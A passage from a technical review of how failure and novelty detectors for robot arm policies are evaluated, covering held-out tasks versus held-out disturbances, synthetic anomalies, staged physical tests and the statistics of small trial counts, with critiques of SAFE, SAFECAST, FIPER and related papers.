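Researchers can hold out every family at once if the detector learns only from nominal data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports such a test on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The researchers calibrated their detector on ten successful, undisturbed runs per task and tested it on 1,800 runs with changes to the camera, sensor noise, starting pose, background, lighting or object layout. The policy's success rate fell from 79% without disturbances to 34–64%, depending on the family.

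They left out a seventh family, reworded instructions, because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those runs. At that rate, 300 runs would contain about 18 successes, too few to estimate a false alarm rate reliably. But the other 282 or so runs, all failures, would have been plenty to estimate a detection rate. Leaving out the family also removed the disturbance that hurt the policy most.

### Unseen tasks are not unseen disturbances

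Many recent detectors for robot arms monitor a vision-language-action model, a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many tasks. Their developers usually hold out tasks rather than disturbances. A new task brings different objects, instructions and movements, but the lighting and the behavior of the joints and camera stay the same. A new disturbance can change these conditions, and it may occur during a task the robot has done many times.

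In *OLED* (2026), each run belongs to one base task and one category of perturbation. Each of ten folds holds out all 20 runs of one task, including its perturbed variants, and uses the other nine tasks as the source pool. This keeps variants of the held-out task from leaking into the pool, but it doesn't exclude any category of perturbation. A test for unknown disturbances has to hold out a category of perturbation across all tasks, and the strictest version would also hold out the task.

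*SAFE* (2025) introduced a detector that reads a policy's internal features and learns from both successful and failed runs. In the LIBERO tests, its developers trained the detector, tuned its settings and calibrated its thresholds on seven tasks, and held out three. But the policies had already been fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the three held-out tasks were new to the detector but not to the policies.

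Averaged over four policy-simulator combinations, one version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.823 on seen tasks and 0.770 on unseen ones, while a simpler version had 0.814 and 0.780. On a real arm with 13 tasks, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on unseen tasks. A nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The developers suggest that the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

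The thresholds carried over less reliably than the scores. In three of five sets of tests, the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks was higher than the developers had set, because successful runs of a new task aren't exchangeable with those used for calibration. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar protocol with three random splits. It does all tuning and calibration on seen tasks, so its thresholds have the same problem.

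Holding out tasks can still change which detector looks best. Huang, Li and colleagues compared ActProbe with the simpler version of the SAFE detector, using only the first quarter of each run. ActProbe measures how much a policy's latest plan differs from its previous one and how large the planned movements are.

| Policy and simulator | ActProbe, seen | ActProbe, unseen | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen |
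|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.773 | 0.589 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.809 | 0.679 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.615 |
| π₀.₅, RoboCasa | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.737 | 0.710 |

On seen tasks, the SAFE detector averages slightly higher than ActProbe, at 0.765 to 0.760. On unseen tasks, ActProbe leads by 0.738 to 0.648. Huang, Li and colleagues argue that internal features mix the appearance of a scene with the policy's behaviour, so a detector trained on them partly memorises its training tasks. The results fit this argument, but the comparison isn't neutral because results on unseen tasks had guided ActProbe's design.

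Elapsed time, which inflated some of the lander scores, can also inflate scores on held-out tasks. The SAFE paper notes that LIBERO ends a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would get a perfect score. To correct for this, all runs of a task were cut to the length of the shortest. ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input, and its AUROC over whole runs reaches 0.991 on unseen LIBERO tasks. If those runs also ended at success, elapsed time could account for much of that score.

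Good results on unseen tasks are some evidence that a detector can handle unknown disturbances. The failures illustrated in the SAFE paper, such as missed grasps, unstable movements and a frozen arm, could have many causes. A detector that recognises a missed grasp in an unfamiliar task might also recognise one caused by an unfamiliar fault. But the test shows only that the detector can identify familiar ways of failing in a new setting. It doesn't cover disturbances that make the robot fail in a new way or distort the detector's own inputs.

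Huang, Li and colleagues also tested a much larger change. They trained and calibrated ActProbe on a simulated arm, then applied it to recordings of a real humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton. It was right in 11 of 24 trials, either staying silent during a success or raising an alarm during a failure. The SAFE detector was right in 5, and a third method in 1. ActProbe did best, but random guessing would have been right in about 12. The third method probably gave the same answer in almost every trial, and almost all the trials probably ended the same way. This suggests that the alarm thresholds set in simulation didn't work on the real robot, though the underlying scores may have transferred better.

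## Synthetic anomalies in training and calibration

Mantegazza and colleagues had anomalies to train on because they created them by scattering sawdust and leaving doors open. Most developers have far fewer abnormal recordings, so many make synthetic anomalies by altering nominal data or generating new data. These examples are easy to make and can improve a detector, but they are much less reliable for testing one, because a detector can learn to recognise the artificial examples and still miss real faults.

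### How developers make them

In *CutPaste*, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) cut a small rectangle out of a photograph of a normal product, sometimes rotated it or changed its colours, and pasted it at a random place in the photograph. They trained a network to distinguish untouched photographs from those with a pasted patch or thin strip. They kept only the network's internal features, fitted a bell curve to the features of normal photographs, and scored new photographs by their distance from its centre. The pasted pieces influence which features the network learns, but they don't set the boundary between normal and abnormal.

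Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, used random noise as synthetic anomalies. They rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1, drew random values for all the variables at once, and trained a classifier to separate normal data from these random points and any real anomalies they had. For the box-carrying arm, such a point might put the gripper at one end of the table and the box in mid-air at the other.

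Developers can also generate whole images. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) repainted generated images in other visual styles and used them to train image classifiers to cope with corrupted photographs (*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*). The repainting lowered the images' quality by a standard measure but made them useful for training, so synthetic examples don't have to look realistic.

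Developers can alter a robot's scene or instruction and run the policy again. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant objects to the table or reworded the instruction, and recorded whether the robot succeeded. If the robot still succeeds, the altered run is a benign shift, not an anomaly.

### Marking empty space as abnormal

Developers add random points to teach a detector that regions without nominal data are abnormal. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to separate recordings of normal lifts from recordings of slow lifts with a heavy box. On a scale where evenly spread data would have density 1, an unusually fast lift has density 0.01 among normal lifts and 0.00001 among heavy-box lifts. The fast lift is rare in both groups but a thousand times more common among normal lifts, so the classifier accepts it as normal.

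Now the developer replaces half the abnormal examples with random points. The abnormal density at the fast lift becomes 0.5 × 0.00001 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.5, which is fifty times the normal density. The classifier therefore flags the fast lift, although no recorded fault causes one. The method relies on the same assumption as a low-density alarm, and its results also depend on the units of measurement.

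Lau and colleagues tested the idea on five datasets, none of them from robots. One contains records of computer network traffic with four types of attack, and they used only one type in training. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for different numbers of random points, with each number given as a multiple of the roughly 70,000 real training examples.

| Attack | Random scores | No random points | 0.001 times | Equal number | 20 times |
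|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (unknown) | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.744 | 0.793 | 0.763 |
| Probe (unknown) | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.503 |
| Remote access (unknown) | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.598 | 0.609 | 0.553 |
| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.298 |

(The paper's text names remote access as the known attack, but its tables list privilege escalation.)

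When trained without random points, the classifier did worse than chance on two of the three unknown attacks. It had learned what one attack looked like and treated unrelated attacks as normal. Adding random points corrected this but made the classifier somewhat worse at detecting the known attack. On thyroid patients' records, random points raised the score for an unknown condition from 0.565 to 0.817 and made it much more consistent between runs.

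About 70 random points gave most of the benefit on the network data. That is too few to fill a space of 119 variables, so the classifier probably learned a simpler rule, such as flagging readings far from the normal ones. Across the five datasets, random points improved the plain classifier on 19 of 24 unknown anomaly categories, but improved DeepSAD, an autoencoder-based detector, on only 9.

### Near-perfect scores on the wrong anomalies

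Lau and colleagues also concluded that their synthetic anomalies were not representative of unknown ones. When they validated their models on normal data, known anomalies and synthetic anomalies, the area under the precision-recall curve was always high and usually perfect, but it could be low on unknown anomalies. The models scored between 0.61 and 0.79 on unknown network attacks with the standard number of random points, and they generally performed poorly on harmful text.

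Random points are easy to recognise when there are many variables. Suppose each of the 25 readings from the box-carrying arm is nearly always in the middle half of its range. A point drawn uniformly at random from those ranges has a probability of 2⁻²⁵, or about one in 34 million, of falling in the middle half on all 25. Almost every synthetic anomaly therefore has at least one extreme reading, and a detector that checks only for extremes will score almost perfectly. The same detector could miss a heavy box on a slow lift, which may produce no extreme readings.

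Such a validation score can't help a developer choose between detectors, because good and mediocre ones both score close to 1. Lau and colleagues didn't rely on it even to decide when to stop training. They used the validation loss, which measures how confidently as well as how often the model is right.

Adding more random points would not help the classifier detect delayed readings, which look like readings from a normal flight. Nominal readings far outnumber the random points that fall among them, so the classifier still learns to accept delayed readings. A developer could make synthetic anomalies from whole stretches of time and include delayed ones, but a delay would then be a known fault.

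### When a crude imitation works

Li and colleagues had better results on real defects. Their detector reached an average AUROC of 0.952 on photographs of 15 types of industrial product and material, without training on any real defect. When they plotted the network's features, the pasted examples hardly overlapped with the real defects. The network had apparently learned to detect breaks in an otherwise regular surface, which real cracks and tears also produce.

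Performance still depended on the type of synthetic anomaly used in training. On carpet, training with pasted patches gave an AUROC of 0.68, while training with thin strips gave 0.95. On metal grids, patches did better, scoring 0.999 against 0.955 for strips. Training a model to predict how far an image had been rotated, a common task for learning to recognise objects, gave an average AUROC of only 0.73 across all 15 categories.

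Li and colleagues designed their edits to create local irregularities because defects in this dataset typically involve cracks or twists. The training data contained no real defects, but the researchers used their knowledge of them to design the edits. The result supports training on crude imitations when developers know roughly what form the damage will take. It is weaker evidence that this training would help detect unfamiliar kinds of defects, such as an otherwise flawless product that is the wrong size.

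### Training and calibrating on altered scenes

SAFECAST keeps the design of the SAFE detector but changes the data used to build it. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues added objects that didn't block the robot's path and had a language model reword each instruction in three ways. They reran the frozen policy under these conditions and added the runs to both the training and calibration data. To keep the training examples varied, they rejected a run if the gripper's path was too similar to that of a run they had already accepted with the same task and outcome.

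In training, the detector learns from both successful and failed altered runs which internal features precede a failure. In calibration, only successful runs set the threshold, which changes over the course of a run, so synthetic failures don't affect it directly. For the policy π₀ in simulation, the calibration data contained 45 successes in ordinary scenes and 53 in altered ones. If clutter raises the risk score of successful runs, including those runs in calibration raises the threshold and prevents false alarms.

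The researchers tested SAFE and SAFECAST with two policies in simulation and two on a real arm. The F1 scores below are averages over nine values of α, the nominal false alarm rate, from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Policy and setting | F1, constant alarm | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | Published AUROC, SAFE | Published AUROC, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.327 | 0.447 |
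| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.594 | 0.801 |
| π₀, real arm | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.263 | 0.381 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.550 | 0.666 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE on both measures in all four cases, though the largest AUROC gain, for OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With π₀ on the real arm, an alarm that always sounds had a higher F1 than either detector. About 58% of those runs failed, which favours such an alarm, but SAFECAST's improvement there was still from a very low base.

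### An AUROC that covers part of the curve

Several of the published AUROC values are below 0.5, but this doesn't mean the detectors did worse than chance. A full AUROC is the area under a curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, for false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rajaprakash and colleagues measured only the area between the points for α = 0.1 and α = 0.9. A constant alarm scores 0 because it gives a single point, which has no area under it.

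The partial area depends heavily on how much of the curve the settings cover. A perfect detector whose settings cover false alarm rates from 0% to 40% has an area of 0.40. A detector that guesses at random scores slightly higher if its settings cover rates from 0% to 90%, with an area of 0.9²/2, or 0.405.

The results for π₀ in simulation show this effect clearly. Its detectors caught essentially every failure at every setting, so their false alarm rates follow from the published F1 scores. If p is the share of runs that fail, here 35.7%, then

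false alarm rate = [2p / (1 − p)] · (1/F1 − 1).

SAFE's F1 fell from 0.807 at the strictest setting to 0.652 at the loosest, which implies that its false alarm rate rose from about 27% to 59%. That range is 0.33 wide, which matches SAFE's published AUROC. SAFECAST's false alarm rate rose from 13% to 58%, a range of 0.45, which also matches its published AUROC. SAFECAST's AUROC was higher only because its settings covered a wider range of false alarm rates.

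However, the range was wider for a good reason. At the strictest setting, SAFECAST halved the false alarms without missing any more failures, and its false-alarm rate of 13% was close to the nominal 10%. This result is more useful than the AUROC. Elapsed time may partly explain the perfect detection rate, and it can also inflate other LIBERO results.

### How much the test resembled the training

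The simulated tests used disturbances from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which groups them into seven families. Two of these families, reworded instructions and changes to the layout of objects, are the same kinds of alterations as those in SAFECAST's training. In the published set for the same group of tasks, they account for 354 and 312 of 2,293 cases, or 29% together. The actual overlap is smaller because some layout changes move the target object instead of adding other objects.

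SAFECAST was therefore tested mostly on unfamiliar kinds of disturbance, but the main scores pool all the families. If the 29% applies to the test runs and successful runs are spread evenly over the families, the false-alarm rate in the matching families would have to fall by nearly 50 points to account for the whole 14-point drop. Some of the improvement probably carried over to other families, though separate scores would be needed to confirm this.

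The altered runs and the tests overlapped more on the real arm. Both included clutter, new objects and new tasks. The altered runs also included different backgrounds, while the tests added lighting changes and different starting positions, the only two test conditions that were clearly new in kind. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still get worse under conditions unlike their alterations.

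Adding more kinds of alteration didn't reliably help. The researchers tried three types of lighting, three tabletop surfaces and two more ways of phrasing instructions. Pooling these usually gave worse results than using only the original added objects and rewordings, even though the tests included changes in lighting and background. The number of training steps stayed the same, so there may have been too little training on each kind of alteration.

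### What image recognition found about similarity

Researchers in image recognition have studied this kind of overlap more systematically. They train classifiers on altered images to improve recognition of objects in corrupted photographs, an approach that *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes as dominant. The usual test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. To keep the test fair, researchers exclude those exact corruptions from training.

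Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution isn't enough. They trained classifiers with 512 combinations of nine simple image changes, and measured how close the changed images came to each test corruption in a network's feature space. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, classifiers trained on closer images clearly tended to make fewer errors. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, so training on such images prepares a classifier for motion blur even if motion blur itself is left out of training.

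They then created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like the originals, adjusting their strength so that an ordinary classifier performed about equally well on both sets. The table shows by how many percentage points several training methods reduced the error rate on each set.

| Training method | Reduction on the usual corruptions | Reduction on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
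| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, performed about as well as AugMix on the usual test but lost almost all of its advantage on the new one. AugMix, which combines many different changes, kept more than half of its advantage. Variety seems to help, probably because a broad mixture is more likely to include something similar to an unseen corruption.

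Later work supports the importance of similarity, with qualifications. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) found that training worked best when inputs were corrupted about as heavily as in the test, so the severity of corruption matters as well as its kind. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), however, reports that some training alterations improve robustness to corruptions, deliberate attacks and changes of visual style, provided they meet a condition in its theory.

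Fei and colleagues provide comparable evidence for robots. They retrained a policy on more than 20,000 successful runs covering six of their seven perturbation families, leaving out changes to the arm's starting position. Failures fell by 84% for camera changes and by 25% to 50% for the other five families in training. For starting positions, failures fell by only 11%, with the success rate rising from 22% to 30%. The camera angles in training differed from those in the test by 5°, which may explain much of the 84% drop.

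These experiments concern classifiers and policies that learn to tolerate a disturbance, whereas a novelty detector has to report it. Similarity may matter for detectors too, but the percentages don't apply to them. A detector trained to ignore harmless blur could even become worse at reporting harmful blur.

### Fair training material, circular tests

Developers can fairly train a detector on synthetic anomalies, even unrealistic ones, as long as the deployed detector receives the same training. The value of these anomalies depends on how well the detector then handles disturbances that the developers didn't imitate. The simplest way to measure this is to train one copy of the detector with the synthetic examples and one without, then compare the two on families of perturbations unlike any of those examples.

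The score becomes circular when the test examples come from the same generator as the training examples. Drawing new random points or pasting patches in new places doesn't help, because the detector has already learned how that generator works. A closely related generator causes a milder form of the same problem. *BIRD* (2025) trained networks on 15 image corruptions and tested what they had learned on four "held out" ones, one from each of the same four categories. For example, training included Gaussian noise and defocus blur, and testing included speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Mintun and colleagues had already warned that the four test corruptions were too similar to the other 15 to serve as a separate check.

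Calibration data need the same separation. If reworded instructions helped set the threshold, the false alarm rate on more reworded instructions shows whether the calibration worked, but not how the detector will respond to a new kind of benign shift. SAFECAST's results for rewordings and added objects therefore belong in a separate row from its camera and lighting results.

Synthetic anomalies can expose a faulty detector. If a detector misses one that places a gripper and a box in impossible positions, it probably has a bug or a badly set threshold, and its developers can find that out without breaking anything. But catching every such example doesn't show that the detector will notice a heavy box.

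## Staged disturbances on robot arms

Researchers can test whether a detector notices a heavy box by giving the robot one. In staged tests like this, they change the task, for instance the objects, the camera, the lighting or the arm's starting pose, and then run the policy. Simulation allows thousands of such runs, but researchers may do only twenty per task on a real arm, which is often too few to tell a good detector from a mediocre one.

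### Staging, labelling and cost

A physical test starts with successful runs in the ordinary scene, which set the alarm threshold. For each trial, the researchers then change the scene, run the policy, record it, judge the outcome and reset the scene. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) needed roughly a minute per trial for three tabletop tasks, including the reset, so their 2,331 trials took about 39 hours. They note that evaluations of robot policies usually use fewer than 15 trials per task.

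The shortage also affects the threshold. With ten successful runs and an accepted false alarm rate of 5%, conformal calibration would set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest peak score, but there are only ten scores. The lowest bound on false alarms that ten runs can support is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Both of the main physical tests described below used ten runs per task.

Labelling runs requires a rule for success. Römer and colleagues had an arm fold a rope into a pretzel shape, and counted a run as successful if the rope crossed itself three times and enclosed three separate areas within 70 planning steps. They took the limit of 70 from the longest successful run in the test itself. Researchers also have to decide when to stop a run that is going wrong, which determines how much data from the failure the detector receives.

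The rope task shows that a physical test can capture effects that an injected fault usually doesn't. In some runs, the researchers first rotated the rope about its own axis. The rope's material bends more easily one way than another, so when the robot laid down one end, the rope sprang back towards its earlier shape. This behaviour could not be predicted from the first camera image. A fault injector could reproduce it only if its programmers had already modelled the rope's stiffness.

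A physical change also usually introduces several differences at once. A pan left in the background adds an unfamiliar shape and casts a shadow, and the arm may bump into it. Any wear on the arm is also present in every trial, although none of the tests in this section varied it on purpose.

### FIPER: an alarm that needs two signals

Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, uses two signals, one of which measures how unfamiliar the observations are. The policy's own encoder compresses each observation to between 64 and 512 numbers. A frozen network with random weights turns these into an arbitrary output, and a second network learns to reproduce that output on successful runs. The second network predicts the output poorly when observations are unfamiliar, and its error is the score.

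The other signal measures how scattered the policy's planned movements are. The policy generates its next movements partly at random, so FIPER draws 30 to 256 proposals, sorts the planned gripper positions into the cells of a grid and computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of proposals in each cell. Suppose half the proposals pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, each group within a single cell. The entropy is only 1 bit, compared with 4 bits if the proposals were spread evenly over 16 cells. The variance would be high even with just these two clear plans, so using it instead of entropy would misclassify the choice between them as confusion.

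FIPER adds up each of its two scores over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. It requires both because an unfamiliar scene may be harmless, and scattered proposals may only reflect varied demonstrations. In tests on five tasks, three of them simulated, the combined alarm caught 91% of failures and stayed silent in 65% of successful runs. With the same kind of threshold, an alarm that needed only one of the signals caught every failure but stayed silent in just 5% of successful runs.

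A false alarm rate of 35% is still far above the 1% to 10% for which Römer and colleagues set their thresholds. The best-scoring thresholds, which vary over the run, have no conformal guarantee. Many of the successful test runs were also disturbed, so they weren't exchangeable with the calibration runs. In the simulated sorting task, for example, the robot succeeded in 89% of runs before the researchers changed the blocks' dimensions and moved the target boxes, and in 57% afterward. A constant threshold, which has the guarantee for undisturbed runs, cut false alarms to 13% but caught only 59% of failures.

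These disturbances were absent from the detector's training data, but they influenced its design. Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and time-window lengths based on scores on the same five tasks. They tuned the rival detectors the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, though FIPER had two windows to tune and each rival had one.

### Ten failures out of ten

Each of the two physical tasks had 20 test runs, all disturbed. In the rope task, ten runs failed, six after the researchers shifted the rope vertically, two after they shifted it horizontally and two after they turned it about its axis. FIPER detected all ten failures and raised false alarms in three of the ten successful runs.

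In the other task, a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table from varying starting poses. The recordings came from tests of an earlier detector, Sentinel. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel as monitoring for inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress. FIPER's developers therefore did not choose how the chair was disturbed, though they could see the results while choosing their settings. FIPER caught every failure and raised false alarms in about 7% of successful runs. The published success rate of 67% doesn't give a whole number of successes in 20 runs, so there were probably six or seven failures.

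Suppose the true detection rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance of catching ten failures out of ten is p¹⁰. Setting this equal to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, gives

p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69.

A detector that misses almost a third of such failures could therefore still get a perfect score. The three false alarms in ten are compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The rope that sprang back is the most interesting disturbance because no one could predict it from the first image, but there were only two such failures. Catching both is compatible with an underlying detection rate as low as 16%.

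A detector would have to catch 72 out of 72 failures to raise the lower limit to 95%. If the policy fails in half of its disturbed runs, collecting 72 failures takes about 144 runs of a single task. Even then, the figure would apply only to the staged disturbances. The formula also treats the ten rope failures as independent, but six came from the same kind of shift and probably resembled one another.

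### Disagreement between two copies of a policy

Römer also led *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, which tests a single score on many more runs. Its policies turn random noise into a movement in small steps, each along a velocity that the network computes. The researchers fine-tune the same pretrained policy twice, with the training data in a different order each time. At run time, one copy generates the movement, and at points along the way the other computes the velocity it would have used. The score grows with the difference between the two velocities.

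For idealised velocity fields u₁ and u₂, the researchers prove that

D = ∫₀¹ [s/(1 − s)] · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds,

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), E is an average over the partly formed movements of the first copy, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The detector approximates this integral with a few values of s. The second copy adds 89 milliseconds to a planning step that otherwise takes 170.

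Training pushes the copies to agree only on scenes like those in the data, so disagreement can indicate a scene the policy hasn't learned. But the copies share a pretrained base and the same demonstrations, so they can also make the same mistake, and then the disagreement score stays low while the robot fails.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rate for failures and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Their detector scored 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus and 0.73 on a real arm. Averaged over three sets of tests, it raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unusual observations, one of which is FIPER's first signal. These averages are raised by a simulated pushing task with no disturbance, where each detector raised no alarm in at least 86% of successful runs. On LIBERO-Plus alone, the figures were 66%, 37% and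 35%.

The results for each perturbation family show where the false alarms came from. The competing detector in the table scores how improbable an observation is, given the policy's training data.

| Family | Policy succeeded | Failures caught, disagreement | False alarms, disagreement | Failures caught, rival | False alarms, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 34% | 90% | 46% | 99% | 68% |
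| Sensor noise | 37% | 94% | 34% | 100% | 69% |
| Starting pose | 39% | 91% | 35% | 99% | 51% |
| Background | 55% | 94% | 40% | 99% | 67% |
| Lighting | 60% | 94% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| Object layout | 64% | 86% | 23% | 98% | 50% |

The detection rates are similar across disturbances, which is surprising given how much results on the simulated lander varied from fault to fault. This may be partly because only failures count as positives here, so a disturbance too mild to make the policy fail can't count as a miss. The false alarm rates vary more. The researchers set the threshold so that about one in ten undisturbed successes would trigger it, and under disturbance the rate was two to five times that. Moving the camera produced twice as many false alarms as changing the object layout, so a developer who had tested only layout changes would have underestimated the effect of a moved camera.

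### The family that was left out

The averages omit reworded instructions, the family in which the policy almost always failed. Based on the published success rates, the other six families contained about 933 failures, and the disagreement detector caught about 855 of them (92%). Including the omitted family would have added about 282 failures, nearly a quarter of the new total. The pooled detection rate would then have been 94% if the detector had caught all of the added failures, 82% if it had caught half, and 70% if it had caught none.

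The disagreement score would probably have caught a good share of the failures. In a separate experiment, the researchers reworded instructions by increasing amounts and found that disagreement rose as the success rate fell. This shows only that the score responds to wording, not how many failures would have crossed the threshold.

In FIPER's tests, Römer and colleagues similarly replaced a three-block stacking task with a one-block version because the policy hardly ever completed the full task. Rules like these favour disturbances that the policy survives about half the time, but its success rate under an unforeseen condition could be much higher or lower.

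### What the real arm added

To test the disagreement score physically, the researchers put unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background of three tasks. The policy failed in 67 of 152 runs. The detector caught 60% of the failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. The competing detector from the table caught 90% of the failures but raised false alarms in 51% of successful runs.

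Detection rates depended on the task as well as the disturbance. With new background objects, the disagreement detector caught 86% of failures when the arm put a bowl on a plate, 64% when it stacked bowls and 30% when it put a toy brick in a drawer. In the drawer task, the rival detector had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.71 compared with 0.60.

Overall, the rival detector's balanced accuracy was 0.70, three points below the disagreement detector's 0.73. The published uncertainty of ±0.01 on the 0.73 covers only the choice of calibration runs. If the 152 test runs are treated as a sample too, the standard error is about 3.5 points. A paired comparison could be more precise, since both detectors scored the same runs, but the three-point lead alone is weak evidence that disagreement works better on real arms.

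The physical test also measured FIPER's two signals separately. Unfamiliar observations triggered an alarm in 98% of failures, but scattered proposals did so in only 22%, so an alarm that required both could have caught at most 22% at those thresholds. This isn't a fair rerun of FIPER, because the policy was different and the thresholds were constant. Still, it shows that requiring both signals relies on the policy's proposals also scattering before a failure. That mostly happened in FIPER's own five tasks, but it may not happen with an unforeseen fault. For example, if a gripper's pads have worn smooth, the cup can slip while every proposal still directs the arm to the shelf.

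Tolerating benign shifts thus means missing more failures. Detectors that flag unusual observations raised far too many false alarms in these tests, but they caught nearly every failure. An operator who worries mainly about unforeseen problems might reasonably prefer them despite the interruptions.

### From 0.991 in simulation to 0.84 on a robot

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the policy's internal activity. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. An automatic rule matched features to facts such as "the gripper is about to close" or "the bowl is in the gripper". They then trained a small model on successful and failed runs to identify which patterns of features accompany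 failure. Because it learns from failures, the monitor isn't a pure novelty detector.

In one simulated test, the researchers moved objects by up to 13 centimetres and rotated them by up to 45°, which made 120 of the first 400 attempts fail. On new layouts, with 77 failures and 88 successes, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.991. It caught 99% of failures, typically ten steps after the failure began, and raised false alarms in 3% of successes. The training failures also came from moved and rotated objects, so the test did not include a new kind of disturbance.

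A real robot arm had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. It failed in 11 of 19 attempts, always at the lid step. The best monitor caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the 8 successes. Its AUROC was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. Ahmed and colleagues had specified all the monitor variants in advance, but they picked this one because it scored best. Their main version had an AUROC of 0.70, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.95, which includes chance (0.5). In a cup-stacking task, a different variant scored best, with an AUROC of 0.70.

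With 11 failures and 8 successes, the AUROC is computed from only 88 failure-success pairs. Moving a single successful run from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 11/88, or 12.5 points.

Ahmed and colleagues instead attribute the drop in scores from simulation to the robot to short recordings of failures. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with about 65% in simulated runs of another policy. When they cut that policy's simulated data down to the robot's numbers of successes and failures, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. Short recordings are therefore a plausible reason for the robot's low scores, although those scores remain imprecise.

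The cup task also included a small, unplanned test of an unfamiliar failure. The monitor detected all six failures at the second cup but none of the four at the first. According to Ahmed and colleagues, those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned about. Four runs are too few to prove much, but they fit the pattern that a detector trained on examples works best on failures like those examples.

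### What researchers choose to stage

The physical disturbances in these tests are a moved rope, a turned chair, some fruit and a pan, and different arrangements of cups. SAFECAST's tests on a real arm used clutter, new objects, lighting and starting positions. Researchers also placed most of the puddles and sawdust in the patrolling robot's tests. All of these disturbances are safe, cheap, easy to reverse and easy to name. None of the tests included a motor fire, a cable that frayed and failed halfway through a lift, or a child reaching for the gripper. There are good reasons to leave such conditions out, but as a result the most harmful conditions are the least likely to be tested.

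The effort of running trials also limits how many combinations can be tested. Three camera positions, three table heights and 121 object positions give 1,089 combinations for one task, even with the lighting fixed. Liao and colleagues used this grid, though some combinations were out of the arm's reach, and asked whether a program could choose trials better than chance.

Their method starts with 30 random trials. A statistical model then predicts the policy's score for every untested combination and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and the program picks the trial that should reduce the uncertainty most. This repeats until 100 trials have been run. To check the method, the researchers first ran all 2,331 combinations across three tasks and then replayed the selection on the stored results. Choosing trials this way typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to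 40 fewer trials out of 100.

They also found that the policy was most sensitive to the object's position, less to the camera and least to the table's height, although this ranking depends on how far they moved each one. When they changed two factors together, the loss in performance was roughly the sum of the separate losses. If that held more widely, developers could predict the effect of many combinations from single changes. However, this result is about the policy's score, and the responses of an alarm with a threshold may not add up in the same way.

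Liao and colleagues evaluated policies, not detectors, but their method could be adapted to test detectors. The program could select combinations in which the robot is likely to fail without setting off an alarm, which would reveal a detector's weaknesses sooner than random trials would. Because this selection would favor misses, developers could not calculate the detection rate directly from the chosen trials. They would have to estimate it from the model's predictions over the whole grid.

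The savings would allow more trials, which would narrow intervals like the one around ten out of ten but would not add new kinds of disturbance. Liao and colleagues kept the lighting and the objects' orientation constant, so their program could not have detected an effect of either one.

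## Blind tests and field records: novelties the developers did not choose

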